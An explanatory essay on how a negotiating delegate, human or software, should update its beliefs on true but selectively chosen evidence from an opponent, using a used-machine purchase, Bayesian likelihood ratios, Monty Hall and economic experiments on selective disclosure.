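# How a negotiating agent should update on arguments chosen by its opponent

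## The delegate, the opponent and the problem of selected evidence

People and organizations often negotiate through representatives. A company sends a purchasing manager to buy equipment, a defendant sends a lawyer to settle, and people now delegate some negotiations to software. The person or organization being represented is the principal, and the representative, human or AI, is the delegate. The principal gives the delegate a mandate, which is a set of instructions that includes the worst terms the delegate may accept. The delegate negotiates with an opponent, who usually knows things about the deal that the delegate does not and decides which of them to bring up.

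The opponent can do a lot with that decision without lying. It can choose the true statements most likely to move the delegate and leave out the rest. Evidence selected for its effect on the listener is called filtered evidence, and it is common outside negotiation too. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a journalist who picks stories by how they reflect on a candidate, a defense lawyer who picks exhibits to win an acquittal, and a firm that advertises only some features of its product. Since at least 1981, when Paul Milgrom published the model on which Farina and colleagues build, economists have formally studied how far such evidence should move a listener who reasons well and knows that someone selected it.

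### A used machine and its inspection records

Suppose a delegate is buying a used machine that is either sound or faulty. Before seeing any paperwork, the delegate thinks the two are equally likely. A sound machine is worth $50,000 to the principal and a faulty one $10,000. The seller wants $38,000.

The seller also has a file of past inspection records, each graded from A to D, and chooses which to show. The delegate can confirm that any record it sees is genuine, so the records are verifiable evidence, meaning evidence that an opponent can withhold but cannot forge.

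Inspections are imperfect. Sound machines sometimes get bad grades and faulty ones sometimes get good grades, at these rates:

| Grade | Sound machine | Faulty machine | Likelihood ratio | Probability of soundness after one random record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| D | 10% | 45% | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The percentages come from a laboratory experiment by Farina and colleagues, which used a red urn and a yellow urn in place of the two kinds of machine and lettered balls in place of the records.

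The last two columns need some vocabulary. The delegate's starting probability that the machine is sound, here 0.5, is its prior. The probability it holds after taking in some evidence is its posterior, and Bayes' rule gives the route from one to the other. Say the delegate reaches into the file without looking and pulls out an A. It weighs the chance of getting an A from a sound machine against the chance of getting one at all:

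0.45 × 0.5 / (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.225 / 0.275 ≈ 0.82

The same calculation is easier in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds of soundness are 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable that observation is if the claim is true than if it is false, so for an A it is 45/10, or 4.5. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.82 as before. If the inspections are independent, the delegate can keep multiplying as records come in. Two random As give odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. An A and a D cancel exactly, returning the odds to 1 to 1.

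At a probability of 0.5, the machine is worth $30,000 on average, so the delegate should turn down the $38,000 price. The deal breaks even at 0.70. At 0.82, the machine is worth about $42,700, and the delegate should buy. A single A is enough to change the delegate's decision if it was drawn at random from the file.

### The clever arguer

Sellers choose what buyers see from the file. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, describes the resulting problem in a well-known pair of short essays. In one of them, *The Bottom Line* (2007), he imagines two sealed boxes up for auction, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs give evidence about which one. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to carry a blue stamp. A "clever arguer" offers its services to the two owners, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper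 that box B contains the diamond, and only then fills in the lines above with every sign that favors B, leaving out every sign that favors A.

*The Bottom Line* contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who first lists the signs on both boxes and then works out a probability from them. Different signs would have led the inquirer to a different probability. The arguer wrote the conclusion before listing any signs, so it shows only who paid more.

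The blue stamp still has to be accounted for, since it is real and is more common on boxes with diamonds. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) considers a buyer who cannot inspect the boxes and an arguer who is legally required to say only true things, but not to say everything it knows. Each statement is then valid evidence. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that a Bayesian, meaning someone who updates by the rule above, must take account of all the evidence available. So the buyer apparently has to update on the stamp and on every further sign the arguer mentions. Given enough signs to choose from, the arguer "can make you believe anything", which Yudkowsky says "doesn't sound right".

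Suppose a faulty machine has twenty records in its file, in the proportions the table predicts: two As, four Bs, five Cs and nine Ds. Anyone who read the whole file would put the odds at roughly 47,000 to 1 against soundness. The seller shows only the two As and the four Bs, all of them genuine. A delegate that multiplies the likelihood ratios in the ordinary way arrives at odds of about 49 to 1 in favor of soundness, a probability of 0.98, and pays $38,000 for a machine worth $10,000. Selection can also make a sound machine look faulty. A typical sound machine with twenty records has four Cs and two Ds, and a rival dealer who got hold of the file and showed only those six could lower the same delegate's probability of soundness to 0.02.

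This delegate makes a naive update, treating selected items as if they had turned up at random. Economists use "naive" in much the same sense. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a receiver's "naive belief" depends on which tests and results the sender disclosed but does not account for the strategy the sender used to choose them. The delegate can resolve the puzzle by considering that strategy. It has learned that the seller chose to show an A, which is different and usually weaker evidence than learning that a randomly drawn record was an A. The discount is the difference between the two, applied as a reduction in the item's weight to reflect how it was selected.

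The same puzzle arises in sales. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost than some competing models. Even if the chart is accurate, the customer has to wonder which other models the salesman could have included. Economists call such situations persuasion games, in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what they do.

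### Four kinds of message

Records and charts are only part of what an opponent presents in a negotiation, and the same discount does not apply to everything else.

When the opponent presents a checkable fact, such as an inspection record, the delegate can verify it and only has to work out why the opponent showed it this fact and no other. A fact can be checkable without being conclusive. A faulty machine earns an A one time in ten, so no record in the file could prove the machine sound. Farina and colleagues deliberately build this limit into their model, in which the sender knows the truth but can prove only part of what it knows.

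Sometimes the opponent reveals nothing new and argues from facts both sides already have. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study this case in *Using Models to Persuade*. An investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. If the same success rate applies to all five, and the investor began with no view about what that rate was, the sixth has a forecast 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur's advocate proposes that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three count, which raises the forecast to 80%. In the example the constant rate is the true account, but an investor who judges by fit will choose the advocate's account, because it gives the observed run of failures and successes a probability of 8.3%, against 1.7% for the constant rate.

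Someone selling a machine can do the same with a service log that the delegate has read in full. The log shows two breakdowns and then three clean years, and the seller says, "It's been a different machine since we replaced the bearings." That may be true, but the seller has selected an interpretation, and its pool, meaning everything it could have chosen from, has no natural limit. A file might hold only twenty records, but a fluent seller can keep producing new interpretations of them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners do not discount a story because it comes from an interested party. Their main results broadly hold when they let listeners be more skeptical of such parties.

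Some of the opponent's claims about itself, such as "I can't go below $36,000" or "I have another buyer coming at four," are cheap talk, meaning that they are free to make and the listener cannot verify them. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that such claims can still be informative, depending on the speaker's incentives. In its example, a firm is deciding whether to give an applicant, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be happy only in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to misstate her ability, and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, her statement is worthless, because she would make it either way. When the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little, vague claims can still carry information even though precise ones cannot.

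Farrell and Rabin recommend asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" A seller who says another buyer is coming at four o'clock gains from being believed whether or not the buyer exists, so the delegate learns almost nothing from the claim. But if the seller says, "We'd rather deliver in March than in May," the delegate can plan around it, because a seller who preferred May would have little reason to say March. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, which gives some reason to believe human opponents slightly more than their incentives alone would warrant.

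Offers and threats differ from arguments because they change what the delegate can get as well as what it believes. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, distinguishes influencing people through incentives, such as payments or threats of violence, from influencing them through information, and uses the word "persuasion" only for the latter. Suppose the seller drops the price from $38,000 to $28,000. This lowers the deal's break-even probability from 0.70 to 0.45, so a delegate still at its prior of 0.5 should accept even if it believes nothing the seller has said. The delegate should count the price cut as worth the full $10,000, even though the seller chose it to influence the delegate.

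The delegate therefore has reason to ask what the price cut reveals. If owners of faulty machines make such cuts even 1.25 times as often as owners of sound ones, the posterior probability that the machine is sound falls to 0.44, and the deal is no longer a bargain. The delegate has to work out both what the terms are worth at face value, provided they are binding, and what the seller's decision to offer them suggests about the machine, with the usual allowance for motive. A written warranty calls for the same two calculations but tends to come out better, because it reduces what a faulty machine costs the principal and is more expensive for a seller who knows the machine will break. Threats are harder to assess. "Sign today or I sell it to someone else" worsens the delegate's options only if the seller can and will follow through, and the claim that it will is usually cheap talk.

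Opponents also tend to try persuasion before payment. In the model of repeated dealings in *Paying and Persuading* (2025), the sender pays the receiver only after exhausting what it can achieve with information. A delegate facing such an opponent should expect arguments first, then concessions if the arguments fail.

### Which beliefs the opponent is after

An opponent cares about the delegate's beliefs only because they affect which deals the delegate will sign. *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) surveys work on software agents that exchange reasons as well as bids. It calls the set of outcomes an agent would accept the agent's region of acceptability, and notes that a good justification can change it. The survey presents this as an advantage, and often it is. In one of its examples, a union's agent rejects a pension offer without giving a reason, so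 management starts designing another pension plan. The union's real objection was that the offer did not shorten working hours, and one sentence of explanation would have prevented the wasted effort. But a delegate that can learn from what it hears can also be misled by it, and an opponent might try to change several of its beliefs.

The most obvious belief an opponent's arguments could change is the agent's estimate of what the deal is worth. Rahwan and colleagues describe a car buyer who will pay extra for a brand it believes is safer. If that belief is false, an honest argument could correct the buyer's valuation, but the brand's dealer is the person least likely to offer one. The opponent's advantage in information also tends to be largest on questions of value. The seller of a used machine, for example, has its records and has run it for years.

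The next consideration is the delegate's alternatives, the best of which negotiators call the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement, per Harvard's Program on Negotiation). If another dealer has a comparable machine for $34,000, a price of $38,000 looks poor. The seller would like the delegate to think that the other machine is worse or already gone, but the delegate can check by calling the other dealer.

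Beliefs about fairness are harder to check. Hollander-Blumoff argues in *Just Negotiation* that people who regard the process of a legal negotiation as fair are more willing to accept the agreement and keep to it. An opponent therefore gains by seeming fair, whatever the terms. In a sale, the seller usually appeals to fairness by citing what other buyers paid or by proposing to meet in the middle. The prices other buyers paid are facts, but the seller can choose which to quote. The midpoint depends partly on the seller's own asking price, so meeting in the middle is less neutral than it sounds.

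Finally, the opponent may dispute the delegate's reading of its own mandate. Suppose the principal has set a limit of $40,000 for a working machine. A seller might argue that delivery and installation do not count toward the limit, or that any sensible principal would stretch to $43,000 for a machine with grades like these. The seller knows more than the delegate about the machine but almost certainly less about what the principal wants, so its argument provides hardly any evidence on that question, however good it sounds. The delegate can ask the principal instead.

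## Updating on the fact that this item was shown

To allow for the seller's choice of record, the delegate should condition on "the seller showed this A" instead of "this record is an A." The likelihood ratio becomes

P(opponent shows the item | claim is true) / P(opponent shows the item | claim is false)

and the rest of Bayes' rule works as before. Both probabilities depend on the opponent's selection rule, which is the way it decides what to show given what it holds.

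A coin example from Yudkowsky shows how much the update can depend on that rule. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance and would have reported tails just as readily, the odds that the coin favors heads are 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. But if the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06.

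### One A under three selection rules

Suppose the seller of the used machine has exactly two inspection records, and the delegate knows this. The prior is still 0.5. The delegate sees one record, and it is an A.

If the seller picked the record at random, the posterior is 0.82, as in the previous section.

If the seller shows the better of its two records, the delegate will see an A whenever at least one of them is an A. Each record from a sound machine has a 55% chance of not being an A, so the chance that neither is an A is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, and the delegate will see an A 69.75% of the time. For a faulty machine, the chance of seeing an A is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19%.

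Now suppose the record comes from an honest adviser, say an engineer who has read the file and wants the principal to know the worst. The engineer shows an A only if both records are As, which happens with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% for a sound machine and 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% for a faulty one.

| Selection rule | Chance of showing an A if sound | Chance of showing an A if faulty | Likelihood ratio | Probability of soundness |
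|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Show the better record | 69.75% | 19% | 3.67 | 0.79 |
| Show the worse record | 20.25% | 1% | 20.25 | 0.95 |

The seller's A loses some of its weight because a second record multiplies the chance of having an A to show by 1.9 for a faulty machine but by only 1.55 for a sound one. The engineer's A gains weight because it implies that the record the delegate has not seen is also an A, so it carries exactly as much weight as seeing two As.

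The seller had only two records to choose from, so the discount on its evidence is small. At the $38,000 asking price, it doesn't change the decision, since the discounted probability of 0.79 is still above the break-even probability of 0.70. At $42,000 the break-even probability is 0.80, so a naive delegate would buy and one that applied the discount would not. The discount should be much larger when the seller has a larger file to choose from.

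### Monty Hall

The best-known case of people leaving out the selection rule is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 2, which is empty, and offers the contestant a switch to door 3. Marilyn vos Savant, a magazine columnist, answered in 1990 that the contestant should switch. She received thousands of letters, and many professional mathematicians insisted that she was wrong, as Rosenthal (2005) recounts in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*.

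She was right under the usual rule that the host always opens an empty door the contestant did not pick. If the prize is behind door 3, the host has to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he can open either door 2 or door 3, and presumably opens each half the time. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 2 when the prize is behind door 3 as when it is behind door 1, so switching wins with probability 2/3.

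Yudkowsky gives two other rules that lead to different answers. If the host always opens door 2, wherever the prize is, finding it empty leaves doors 1 and 3 equally likely. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the contestant should stay. The contestant sees the same empty room under each rule. Reasoning that two doors remain, so the chances must be even, is a naive update that happens to be correct for the host who always opens door 2.

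### When the naive update is correct

Statisticians studying missing data have worked out exactly when the naive update is safe. Heitjan and Rubin published the condition in 1991, and it goes by the name "coarsening at random." A coarse report narrows the truth down to several possibilities without singling one out, as when the host reveals that the prize is behind door 1 or door 3. The condition is that, for any report U, the speaker must be equally likely to give it in every situation where it is true. For any two such situations w and w′ that the listener considers possible,

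P(speaker reports U | w) = P(speaker reports U | w′)

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, conclude that this condition rarely holds. The Monty Hall problem illustrates why. Suppose the contestant picks door 1. If the prize is behind door 3, the host must open door 2. For the naive update to be correct when he opens door 2, he must also be certain to open it when the prize is behind door 1. But then he would open door 3 only when the prize was behind door 2, so a contestant who saw door 3 open should switch. No rule for choosing which door to open makes the naive update correct in both cases. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only when the possible reports never overlap, so that the speaker always has only one true report to give.

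Reports from a file of records overlap, but the condition can still hold if the grades don't influence which record the seller shows. It holds if the seller always shows the latest inspection or chooses by coin toss, but not if the seller shows the better record. Suppose the first record is an A. A seller who shows the better record will certainly show it if the second is worse, but might show either if the second is also an A. Faulty machines are more likely to have a worse second record, so the seller is more likely to show the delegate a given A if the machine is faulty than if it is sound.

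Often the delegate will not know the selection rule. Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, look for an update that performs acceptably whatever the rule is. In their example, a speaker rolls a fair die and reports either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. After the report {1, 2, 3, 4}, the naive probability of a 3 is 1/4, but this ignores the fact that a speaker who rolls a 3 or a 4 can give either report. If the speaker then chooses by tossing a coin, about 3,000 of 6,000 rolls will produce the report {1, 2, 3, 4}, and only 500 of those will be 3s, so the right answer is 1/6. When the speaker's rule is unknown, 1/6 also limits the listener's worst-case expected loss, at least under logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for giving a low probability to what turns out to be true.

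This is a cautious method, built for a speaker who might be trying to make the listener's predictions as bad as possible. Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that such speakers are rare, and that a company, for instance, is more likely to want its performance to look good. A delegate that knows what its opponent wants can usually do better by assigning probabilities to the plausible rules. Suppose it thinks the seller is equally likely to pick at random or to show the better record, and that the seller's choice of rule doesn't depend on the machine's condition. It averages the chances of seeing an A under the two rules, which gives 57% for a sound machine and 14.5% for a faulty one, for a posterior of 0.80 that the machine is sound. It should also become more suspicious of the seller, because showing the better record produces As more often. The probability that the seller is doing so rises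 from 0.50 to 0.62.

### What selection can do to the average

A delegate that models the selection rule correctly has a guarantee, which follows from one line of probability theory. Let H be the claim that the machine is sound and E the event that the seller shows an A. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the delegate's prior, and the right side is the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. So the delegate cannot expect to end up more confident than it began. This is the law of total expectation, which Yudkowsky (2007) called "conservation of expected evidence". If seeing an A would raise the delegate's probability, not seeing one must lower it.

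The machine example shows the guarantee at work, and also how it fails. The seller again holds two records and shows the better one.

| Grade shown | How often | Correct posterior | Naive posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| B | 27% | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| C | 18% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| D | 11% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Half of the machines are sound, and the correct posteriors average 0.50, while the naive ones average 0.61. The seller has raised the naive delegate's average estimate without making a false statement. The delegate can also overcorrect. If sellers pick at random and the delegate assumes that they show their better record, its posteriors average 0.37, and it will turn down sound machines.

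The guarantee applies only to the average over all the machines the delegate might be facing, sound and faulty together. A seller who knows that its machine is sound can expect a delegate that updates correctly to end up, on average, assigning a probability of 0.65 to the machine being sound. If the seller knows that the machine is faulty, it can expect 0.35. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, proves a general result of this kind. Under certain ordering conditions, when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better information to bring the other closer to their own starting view. An opponent with a good case therefore has good reason to make it, and to expect a careful delegate to move toward its view.

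The seller can still gain by showing records despite this guarantee. At a price of $38,000, a delegate that keeps its prior of 0.5 never buys. A delegate that updates correctly on the seller's better record buys whenever that record is an A, which happens 44% of the time. Its average belief is still 0.5, but an A raises its belief to 0.79, which is above the break-even point. The principal also gains, because a machine with a 0.79 chance of being sound is worth about $41,400.

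### Why weak support can lower belief

A B record drawn at random raises the probability that the machine is sound from 0.50 to 0.56. The same B lowers it to 0.40 if the seller chose it as the better of two records, because the delegate then knows that the file contains no A, and a sound machine would have had one about 70% of the time. At a price of $30,000, a delegate that treated the B as randomly drawn would buy, but one that accounted for the seller's choice would value the machine at about $26,000 and refuse.

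People make this inference in everyday life. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested it on 95 Cardiff University undergraduates. The students read a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics at Newcastle University and rated, from 0 to 100, whether the university should accept him. They rated him again after reading a reference. In one group's reference, the teacher who had taught James mathematics throughout his A-levels wrote that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Another group read the same remark from a personal tutor who met him once a term. A third read the teacher's remark after a paragraph in which the teacher praised James's mathematical ability.

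The remark lowered ratings when it was all the mathematics teacher said (t(31) = 2.93, p < .01), but raised them when it followed the strong paragraph (t(31) = 2.98, p < .01). It had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor, who would not have known how good James was at mathematics. Harris and colleagues explain this with the same likelihood ratio as before, applied to what the referee left out. Silence about James's ability counts against him if a referee is less likely to stay silent about a good mathematician than about a poor one. This is true of a teacher who knows James and wants to help him.

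Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely the referee would be to praise James's mathematics, criticize it or not mention it, if he were good at the subject and if he were not. Applying Bayes' rule to those answers gave predictions that correlated .43 with the students' final ratings, which is respectable for a model with no adjustable parameters but leaves most of the variation unexplained. A finer test had little power because only four of the 62 students in the comparison gave answers implying that faint praise should do no harm. None of the four marked James down.

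*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) reports a larger experiment that resembles a negotiation more closely. In its Stick Contest, two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but a judge cannot. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides that it is below. Each may reveal one stick. Of the 804 people recruited online, 723 finished the task, passed attention checks and were included in the analysis. Participants first looked at an example set and said which stick each contestant would show. They then acted as judges of a new set and gave their opinion after seeing one stick.

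A stick just barely on the contestant's side, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "long," slightly favors that side when taken at face value. Among the 485 participants who had expected contestants to show their strongest stick, this weak stick backfired, and average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Among the 238 who had not expected this, the average was 50.1. Participants' reading of the evidence varied with the selection rule they assumed, as the conditioning rule requires.

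The 485 still updated less than they should have if they were sure of their model. If every whole number of inches from 1 to 9 is equally likely for each stick, and 6 inches is the longest of the five, the chance that the average is above 5 is about 3%. They may have been unsure that the contestant would show the longest stick, or they may have discounted too little. The cause of the difference between the two groups is also uncertain, because Barnett and colleagues did not assign people their expectations, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as attention. Everyone had also just thought about which stick a contestant would choose, which delegates in real negotiations are not prompted to do.

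Weak supporting evidence can also lower belief when no opponent chose it, and then the drop looks more like a mistake. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* describes an experiment in which people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that a bill offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who hadn't, even though other people, shown only the sentence about the credit, rated it as favoring adoption. One explanation is that thinking about a weak cause keeps people from thinking of stronger ones. A delegate whose confidence falls after a weak argument should therefore check that it has a reason to think the opponent would have produced something better.

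The right update also depends on whether the opponent has finished arguing. In a comment under his essay on filtered evidence, Yudkowsky describes what a listener should believe while a clever arguer is still talking. The listener's probability starts at 0.5 and rises with each argument, since each one rules out the possibility that the arguer had fewer. It drops sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because no more arguments are coming. Another commenter added that a weak opening can lower belief before the end, since people usually start with their stronger arguments. If lightning struck the arguer before the first argument, the listener should stay at about 0.5.

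### Whether a hired arguer's case is evidence at all

*The Bottom Line* treats the clever arguer's written conclusion as evidence only of who paid more. The blogger dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a paid advocate's arguments can still be weak evidence, whereas some readers of *The Bottom Line* conclude that a delegate should give them no weight. dkl9's reason is that making a convincing argument is hard, and for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot do it. Convincing arguments are then more common for true claims than for false ones, so hearing one is some evidence that the claim is true.

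The two positions are compatible, because one is about the conclusion and the other is about the evidence offered for it. A seller would say "this machine is sound" whether or not it was, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. Showing an A is evidence, because a seller with two records can do that 70% of the time if the machine is sound and 19% of the time if it is faulty, whatever the seller's motive. *The Bottom Line* allows that even the conclusion may carry a little information, since owners who expect a good case may be more eager to hire an arguer, or owners who fear a bad one may bid more. It also warns readers against using "my opponent is a clever arguer" to dismiss whatever they dislike.

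The reply by dkl9 mistakenly suggests that a listener would ignore an argument that failed to convince. By conservation of expected evidence, if a good argument would have raised the listener's probability, a bad one has to lower it. *Updating on Bad Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns a probability of 0.1 to the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish having been intelligent, and whose friend Richard disagrees. Suppose Richard would find a good argument 60% of the time if he were right and 20% of the time if he were wrong. A good argument should then raise the probability to 0.25, and a bad one should lower it to about 0.05.

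The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2019, turned this into a rule of thumb. A listener should update toward a claim if an argument for it is stronger than expected, and away from the claim if the argument is weaker than expected. Mediocre arguments from a brilliant advocate should therefore count against the advocate's view. One reader objected that this makes the most brilliant people the least persuasive. Another, Peter Gerdes, pointed out that an argument can be weaker than most arguments for its side and still raise the listener's confidence in the claim, if the listener did not expect to receive an argument at all.

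Both objections apply to the rule of thumb more than to the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the argument is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Brilliant advocates should be held to a high standard only to the extent that they would have argued better for a true claim. Gerdes's other objection is harder to answer. He argued that people hardly ever make the best case for what they believe, and that much of what they post online is meant to win status or show loyalty. A seller in a negotiation has more reason to make its best case, but it may still be lazy or badly prepared. If it showed a B because it never opened the second record, the right posterior is 0.56. A delegate that assumes a more careful opponent will arrive at 0.40 instead and may turn down a good machine.

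## How the size of the pool changes what an item proves

When the seller had two records to choose from, the A was only slightly weaker evidence, and the probability that the machine was sound fell from 0.82 to 0.79. A machine that has been in service for years may have dozens of records, and the same A is then much weaker evidence.

### Showing the K best of N

In Farina and colleagues' model, the sender holds N pieces of evidence and can show at most K of them because, for instance, a newspaper has limited space or a buyer has limited patience for checking documents. Both sides know N and K. The sender also knows whether the machine is sound but cannot prove it. The sender wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible, while the receiver wants it to be accurate.

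The model has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, in which the sender always shows its K best items. If the delegate responds more favorably to better grades, showing its best records is an optimal strategy for the seller, whether the machine is sound or faulty. And if every seller does that, better grades are evidence of a sounder machine, so the delegate is right to favor them.

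Other equilibria exist. In one, the seller shows nothing because the delegate would treat any record as a sign of a fault. Farina and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that better evidence always gets a better response, and they prove that only the show-the-best outcome then remains. The assumption fits behavior in their experiment, where receivers' average guess was higher for the better of two messages in 90% of comparisons.

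### One record from a larger file

Let K be 1, so that the seller shows a single record. It shows an A whenever the file contains one. The chance that N records include no A is 0.55^N for a sound machine and 0.90^N for a faulty one, so the likelihood ratio of a shown A is

(1 − 0.55^N) / (1 − 0.90^N)

With ten records, a sound machine's records include at least one A 99.7% of the time, and a faulty machine's do 65.1% of the time. The ratio is 1.53, so the probability that the machine is sound is 0.60. With fifty records, a faulty machine's records include at least one A 99.5% of the time, and the probability of soundness is 0.50, the same as before the delegate saw anything.

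The seller shows a B only when the file contains at least one B and no A. The chance of that is 0.55^N − 0.30^N for a sound machine and 0.90^N − 0.70^N for a faulty one. With ten records, the chances are about 0.25% and 32%, so a machine whose seller shows a B has a 0.008 probability of being sound.

| Records in the file | Chance of showing an A if sound | Chance of showing an A if faulty | Probability of soundness after an A | Probability of soundness after a B | Naive delegate's average belief |
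|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 91% | 34% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 0.60 | 0.008 | 0.77 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 0.50 | almost 0 | 0.82 |

At the $38,000 asking price, the delegate needs a probability of at least 0.70. If the only visible record is an A, the probability meets that threshold when the file holds four records or fewer. With five, it drops to 0.699, and the delegate should walk away.

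The naive delegate's beliefs, in the last column, should average 0.50, as the correct ones do. With ten records, they average 0.77, because the seller shows an A 82% of the time and the delegate's belief is 0.82 after an A, 0.56 after a B, and so on. The delegate buys whenever it sees an A. The machines it buys are worth about $34,200 on average, so the principal loses about $3,800 on each purchase.

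### Imitation and revelation

A larger pool makes a good grade weaker evidence that a machine is sound, because owners of faulty machines more often have an A to show and so look like owners of sound ones. Farina and colleagues call this the imitation effect. A larger pool also makes a bad grade stronger evidence against the machine, because a seller who shows a B had nothing better in a larger file. They call this the revelation effect.

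The two effects have opposite influences on how much the delegate learns overall. Farina and colleagues measure this by informativeness, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's estimate, which is 0 if the receiver learns nothing and 1 if it learns everything. When the seller shows one record, with these grade rates, the predicted informativeness rises from 0.48 at N = 1 to 0.59 at N = 4, then falls to 0.45 at N = 10 and 0.05 at N = 50. A delegate that can see only one record therefore learns more from the best of four than from one drawn at random.

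When the seller can show three records, the predictions are 0.70 for N = 3, 0.85 for N = 10 and 0.24 for N = 50. The prediction rises at N = 10 because a sound machine with ten records has at least three As 90% of the time and a faulty one only 7%, so sellers of the two kinds of machine usually have to show different records. If the seller shows three As, the probability that the machine is sound is 0.99 if they are the whole file, 0.93 if they are the best of ten and 0.53 if they are the best of fifty.

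If K stays fixed and N keeps growing, informativeness always approaches zero in this model. A machine in any condition has some chance of receiving each grade, so a large enough file will almost certainly contain K As. Eventually almost every seller shows K As, and the delegate learns almost nothing from them. A bad grade would still reveal a lot, but hardly any seller shows one.

Whether selection helps a delegate depends on what the delegate needs to find out. The table shows the principal's expected gain per machine offered, at three asking prices, when the delegate updates correctly.

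| Asking price | One record drawn at random | Best of four records |
|---|---|---|
| $38,000 | $1,300 | $640 |
| $30,000 | $4,000 | $5,650 |
| $20,000 | $10,750 | $11,900 |

The delegate is initially inclined to refuse at $38,000, so it needs convincing good news, and imitation has made good news less convincing. At $20,000 it would buy without seeing any records, so it needs a reliable warning instead, and revelation has made warnings more reliable.

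*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports the same pattern in a laboratory experiment. A researcher could use private information to pick a favorable sample, and an evaluator decided whether to approve the result. The possibility of manipulation helped evaluators who leaned toward approval or were roughly neutral, and hurt those who leaned against approval. Evaluators departed from the theory in other ways, however, and researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, though the theory predicted it would sometimes hurt them.

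### How people handled it

Farina and colleagues tested their model on 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University in 2023. Each student played 30 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a new partner each round. The sender saw the color of the urn and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red (the equivalent of a sound machine). Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more on average when it was accurate. After every round, both saw the urn's color and all N balls. The six treatments combined K equal to 1 or 3 with N equal to K, 10 or 50. The analysis uses the last 15 rounds, after the students had time to learn.

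Most senders selected heavily. If an A counts as 4 and a D as 1, the message in the one-ball treatments averaged 2.31 when N was 1 and 3.63 when N was 10. Across all treatments, about a quarter of senders followed the show-the-best strategy in all of the last 15 rounds, and 56% did so in at least 80% of them.

A minority of senders showed their best balls only when the urn was red. When it was yellow, they held back the good ones and often showed the worst. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". When K was 3 and N was 10, they made up 9% of senders and earned about 32 points a round, compared with 60 for senders who played close to the equilibrium. When N was 50, they made up 17% and earned about 51 points, compared with 65.

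These senders make an A stronger evidence that the machine is sound. If every seller with fifty records shows an A, the A proves nothing. But if 17% of those with faulty machines refuse to show one, the probability of soundness after an A is 1/(1 + 0.83), or about 0.55. A delegate that applied the full theoretical discount would then be slightly too suspicious.

Receivers became more skeptical as N grew, but not skeptical enough. When they saw a single A and it was the sender's only ball, they guessed 0.82 on average, which is exactly right. When they saw a single A and the sender had fifty balls, they still guessed 0.64. The equilibrium answer is 0.50, so by that standard their guesses fell a little over half as far as they should have.

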